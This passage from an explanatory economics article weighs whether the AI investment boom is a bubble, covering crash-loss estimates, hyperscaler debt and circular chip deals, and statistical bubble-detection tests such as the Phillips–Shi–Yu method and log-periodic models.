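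Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, made a larger estimate in an essay for The Economist that Ara reprinted. She calculated that a crash as large as the dot-com one could cost American households over $20 trillion, about 70 per cent of the country's 2024 GDP. Foreign investors could lose another $15 trillion, according to Finviz. Econbrowser's *What If?* made a narrower calculation, applying a 26 per cent fall to the $51 trillion that American households held in shares and funds in mid-2025.

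| Estimate | Loss of American household wealth | Fall in spending at 2 cents per dollar | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPI | $10 trillion | $200 billion | 0.65% |
| Econbrowser | $13 trillion | $265 billion | 0.9% |
| Gopinath | $20 trillion | $400 billion | 1.3% |

The headline figures are mostly paper losses, and the fall in spending is only a fiftieth as large. The direct loss to society is at most that fall, because people who stop working for rich shareholders can do other work if another employer wants them. EPI concludes that the $200 billion fall in spending it estimates would probably not cause a recession in an otherwise healthy economy. The danger is greater if households have little to fall back on. According to *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, shares make up 21 per cent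 of American household wealth, about a quarter more than at the height of the dot-com boom, and households save less than they did before the pandemic.

AI companies would probably also cut their investment. Aldasoro and his colleagues at the BIS looked at six earlier investment booms, including Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining in the 2000s. In the year after each boom ended, GDP growth was on average more than 1 percentage point lower than during the boom. The largest slowdown followed the American technology boom, even though it was one of the smaller booms. It's hard to tell from six cases how much of the slowdown was caused by the end of the investment boom, because rising interest rates and falling oil prices also contributed in some of them.

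Aldasoro and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the AI boom was not especially large by historical standards, because they put the rise in investment at about 1 per cent of GDP. The five hyperscalers have roughly doubled their spending since 2025, so that comparison now understates the boom's size. But in a crash, Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the fall in production.

If a crash made American GDP 1 per cent lower for a year, the lost output would be worth about $300 billion. That is two thirds of the minimum estimate of this year's real cost of AI spending, $450 billion. A recession could therefore cost as much as building many useless data centres, even if every data centre actually built were useful. The size of the loss would depend largely on how quickly governments and central banks responded, and on who had lent the money.

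### Debt and circular deals

The dot-com crash did much less damage to banks than the housing crash of 2008. EPI explains that internet companies had raised money mostly by selling shares, so when one failed, its shareholders bore the loss and it spread no further. Houses were bought with borrowed money. As prices fell, borrowers defaulted, their lenders could not repay their own debts, and the losses spread to the lenders' creditors.

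AI companies first paid for data centres out of profits, which made their boom look more like the safer of these two cases, but they now borrow much more. According to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. Hyperscalers also rent data centres from separate companies, and the BIS calls the debt on these data centres "shadow borrowing" because most of it stays out of the hyperscalers' own accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have committed to $970 billion of leases, of which $660 billion does not appear on their balance sheets.

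Meta's Hyperion data centre, for example, will cost about $30 billion, and the company that owns it has borrowed $27 billion of that. If the finished data centre were worth 30 per cent less than it cost, the $9 billion loss would wipe out the owners' $3 billion and leave the lenders $6 billion short. Meta has promised to cover much of any shortfall if it ends its lease early, so it would probably bear most of the loss. Meta can afford that, but a financially weaker tenant might default.

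The loss is $9 billion however the owners pay for the building, and a default only moves it from borrower to lender. But defaults can cause new losses if frightened lenders also refuse to finance healthy businesses. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of its annual report, warns that disappointing returns could turn the boom into a "protracted investment bust". Its concerns include building contractors with weak finances and private credit funds, which lend to companies but are not banks. Those funds have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15 per cent of their loans. If they had to cut back, many of the smaller firms that depend on them would have trouble borrowing.

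The same chapter warns about circular deals between suppliers and their customers. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI company, which spends all of the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back, and if the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, the shares have cost it $2.5 billion in labour and materials. It reports $10 billion of sales and a gross profit of $7.5 billion. If its investors expect that profit every year and pay $25 for each dollar of it, the deal adds nearly $190 billion to its market value.

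If the AI company fails, the $190 billion disappears, but society has lost at most the $2.5 billion of resources that went into the chips. The deal is harmless if customers eventually pay the AI company enough to buy chips with its own money. The BIS is concerned that outsiders cannot easily tell whether such deals are harmless, because companies disclose little about the terms and may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender.

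### Comparing prices with expected income

An asset price is a bubble if it is above what the asset's expected future income can justify, so the obvious test is to estimate that income. If a share pays D next year, its income grows at a rate g for ever, and investors require a return of r, then

value = D ÷ (r − g)

A share that pays a $4 dividend is worth $100 if investors require a return of 8 per cent and expect the dividend to grow by 4 per cent a year, and $200 if they expect it to grow by 6 per cent. A price of $200 therefore looks like a bubble to an investor who expects 4 per cent growth but fair to one who expects 6 per cent. Interest rates matter nearly as much. If the required return rises from 8 to 9 per cent, the $100 share falls to $80, although the company is as useful as before.

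The economist Eugene Fama has long raised this point as a general objection. As Wang and Chen explain in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), he argues that any test of whether a price is right also tests a theory of what the right price would be. If the test fails, either the price or the theory may be wrong. Bubbles may still happen, but nobody can prove one from prices alone.

By this kind of test, AI shares look expensive. Goldman Sachs found in November 2025 that their value had already risen by more than $8 trillion, its central estimate of the extra income AI would bring to owners of capital. It warned that investors may price each company as if it will win, though they cannot all win. EPI found that American shares as a whole were more expensive relative to earnings than at any time except around 2000. BIS economists worked backwards from share prices and found that investors expect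 some large technology companies to grow even faster than they have in their short histories.

A false alarm is still possible, because earnings have also grown very quickly. Nvidia's revenue has doubled in a year, and a share price that was 40 times last year's profit may be 20 times this year's.

Aldasoro and his colleagues instead checked whether lenders and shareholders disagree about AI companies. Private credit funds charge AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, and other companies 6.1. The three economists infer that either lenders are underestimating the risk of AI or shareholders are overestimating its profits. But both groups could be right. Lenders should charge the same rate to two companies that each have a one-in-ten chance of failing, even if success would make one worth ten times as much as the other, because all of that extra value would go to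 shareholders.

### Looking for explosive prices

Other tests avoid estimating future income by looking at how prices move. They rely on the fact that a bubble has to keep growing. Suppose investors know that a share is worth $100 but pay $120 because they expect to sell it for more. If they require a 10 per cent return, they must expect the extra $20 to become $22 in a year. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that the extra amount will vanish, it has to reach $27.50 when it survives, because four fifths of $27.50 is $22. The bubble must grow by 37.5 per cent a year for as long as it lasts.

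Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the most widely used test for this pattern in 2015. It works as follows:

1. Take a monthly series, such as the ratio of share prices to dividends, and estimate b in the equation: change this month = a + b × last month's level + effects of recent changes + noise. If b is zero, the series wanders at random. If b is positive, the series is explosive, because it rises faster the higher it gets. With a at zero and b at 0.02, a ratio of 50 tends to rise by 1 and a ratio of 100 by 2.
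2. Divide b by its margin of error, to see whether it is clearly above zero.
3. Repeat this for many periods that start at different dates and end in the same month, and keep the highest result.
4. Simulate thousands of series that wander at random, and find the level that only 5 per cent of them exceed.
5. Move forward a month at a time. The bubble starts when the result rises above that level and ends when it falls back below.

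The test should give a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time, but new technology can make it much less reliable, because a test based only on prices can't distinguish rapid growth in real income from speculation. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated share prices in an economy that was adopting a major technology. Dividends grew faster and faster for a while, then growth returned to normal, and prices never departed from what the dividends justified. The test still detected a bubble in 93 per cent of the simulations when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

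To correct for this, they estimate how much of the rise in prices technology can explain, using national productivity, investment in information technology and the number of patents, and then test only the rest for a bubble. For the Nasdaq in the 1990s, this removed a false alarm in 1996 but still showed a bubble from December 1999 to March 2000. For the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, they found no bubble in the index, even after varying the method in many ways, though there were some signs of one in Tesla and Apple shares.

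This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If overpriced shares encourage companies to build too many data centres, investment in information technology rises, and the method counts that rise as a good reason for high prices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a boom can affect their measures this way. The adjusted test could therefore miss a bubble, though any bubble it detects is probably real. They also found that the link between technology and prices had changed over time, and their data end before the large price movements of 2026.

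The usual tests also assume that prices are equally volatile all the time, so they can mistake a volatile period for a bubble. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) used a test that allows volatility to change and applied it to twelve large technology and chip companies. They found particularly strong signs of a current bubble in Alphabet and TSMC, and signs of earlier bubbles in Tesla (June 2020 to March 2021) and Nvidia (January to August 2024).

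Nvidia's later history is a good reason to be careful with these results. Its shares reached $147 in November 2024, three months after the supposed bubble ended, and its profits have since grown enormously. The test correctly detected explosive growth in the price, but the price was probably not too high.

The dates also vary greatly between methods. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the Nasdaq bubble to April 1995, more than four years before Chen and his colleagues do. The index stood at about 840 that month and never fell below 1,100 in the crash, so investors who sold at the first warning would have done worse than those who held through the crash.

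### Patterns before earlier crashes

Some physicists have tried to predict when a bubble will burst. In their log-periodic models, investors copy one another, so prices rise at an increasing rate and swing up and down more and more quickly as a crash approaches. Wang and Chen give the standard formula, in which p is the price at time t and T is the time when a crash is most likely:

log p = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m × cos(ω log(T − t) − φ)

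The B term describes the accelerating rise and the C term describes the swings. For one value of ω, for example, each peak is half as far from T as the one before, so peaks could come 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before the likely crash.

A researcher fits this curve to past prices by choosing seven numbers, which makes the curve flexible enough to match many ordinary price rises. Small changes in the data can also change T a lot. For these reasons, Wang and Chen warn of false alarms and suggest using the method only alongside other evidence, such as valuations and the return on companies' investments.

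In 2019, Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You took a simpler approach and counted how many past booms had ended in a crash. They found 40 cases since 1926 in which the shares of an American industry had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by a wide margin. In 21 of them, the shares fell by at least 40 per cent within the next two years, so treating every such boom as a bubble would have been wrong nearly half the time. Average returns after a boom were not unusually low, which supports Fama's view that a steep rise alone doesn't show that shares are overpriced.

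A crash was more likely if prices had become more volatile and companies had sold many new shares. Both warning signs are present in 2026. Anthropic's offering was the largest ever, breaking the record SpaceX set in June when it raised $85.7 billion. But a sample of 40 is small, and companies may be selling so many shares because they need money for equipment, not because there is a bubble.

Wang and Chen conclude that only some parts of AI are in a bubble. They are most suspicious of AI developers with very high private valuations, software firms that make little profit, and speculative data-centre projects. They think high profits support much of the value of the largest chip and cloud companies. This is a sensible reading of mixed evidence, but it depends heavily on those profits lasting, and part of them comes from the AI spending in question.

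### Overbuilding without a bubble, and a bubble without overbuilding

None of these tests can establish whether there are too many data centres. Companies can overbuild while their shares are fairly priced, as in a race where every company judges its chances correctly and most of them lose. Governments can also cause overbuilding without any effect from share prices, as in China, where local officials encouraged the construction of many of the data centres that stood idle in 2025.

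A bubble can also form in something nobody can build more of, such as the scrubland in the earlier example. Likewise, AI shares could be far too expensive even when every data centre is full.

Being able to raise money cheaply during a bubble does not give a company sufficient reason to build, though this is often thought to be how bubbles cause overbuilding. Suppose a company is really worth $100 billion, its shares trade at twice their true value, and it sells $10 billion of new shares at that price. It spends the money on a data centre that will be worth only $7 billion. The existing shareholders gain about $2 billion and the new ones lose about $5 billion, so together they are $3 billion worse off. However, the existing shareholders would have gained almost $5 billion if the company had put the money in the bank.

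A company that builds in these circumstances must therefore have another reason, such as a mistaken forecast, fear of its rivals, or investors who bought its shares expecting it to build. Anthropic is unlikely to leave its $93.5 billion in the bank, because it has already promised to buy far more computing than that would pay for.
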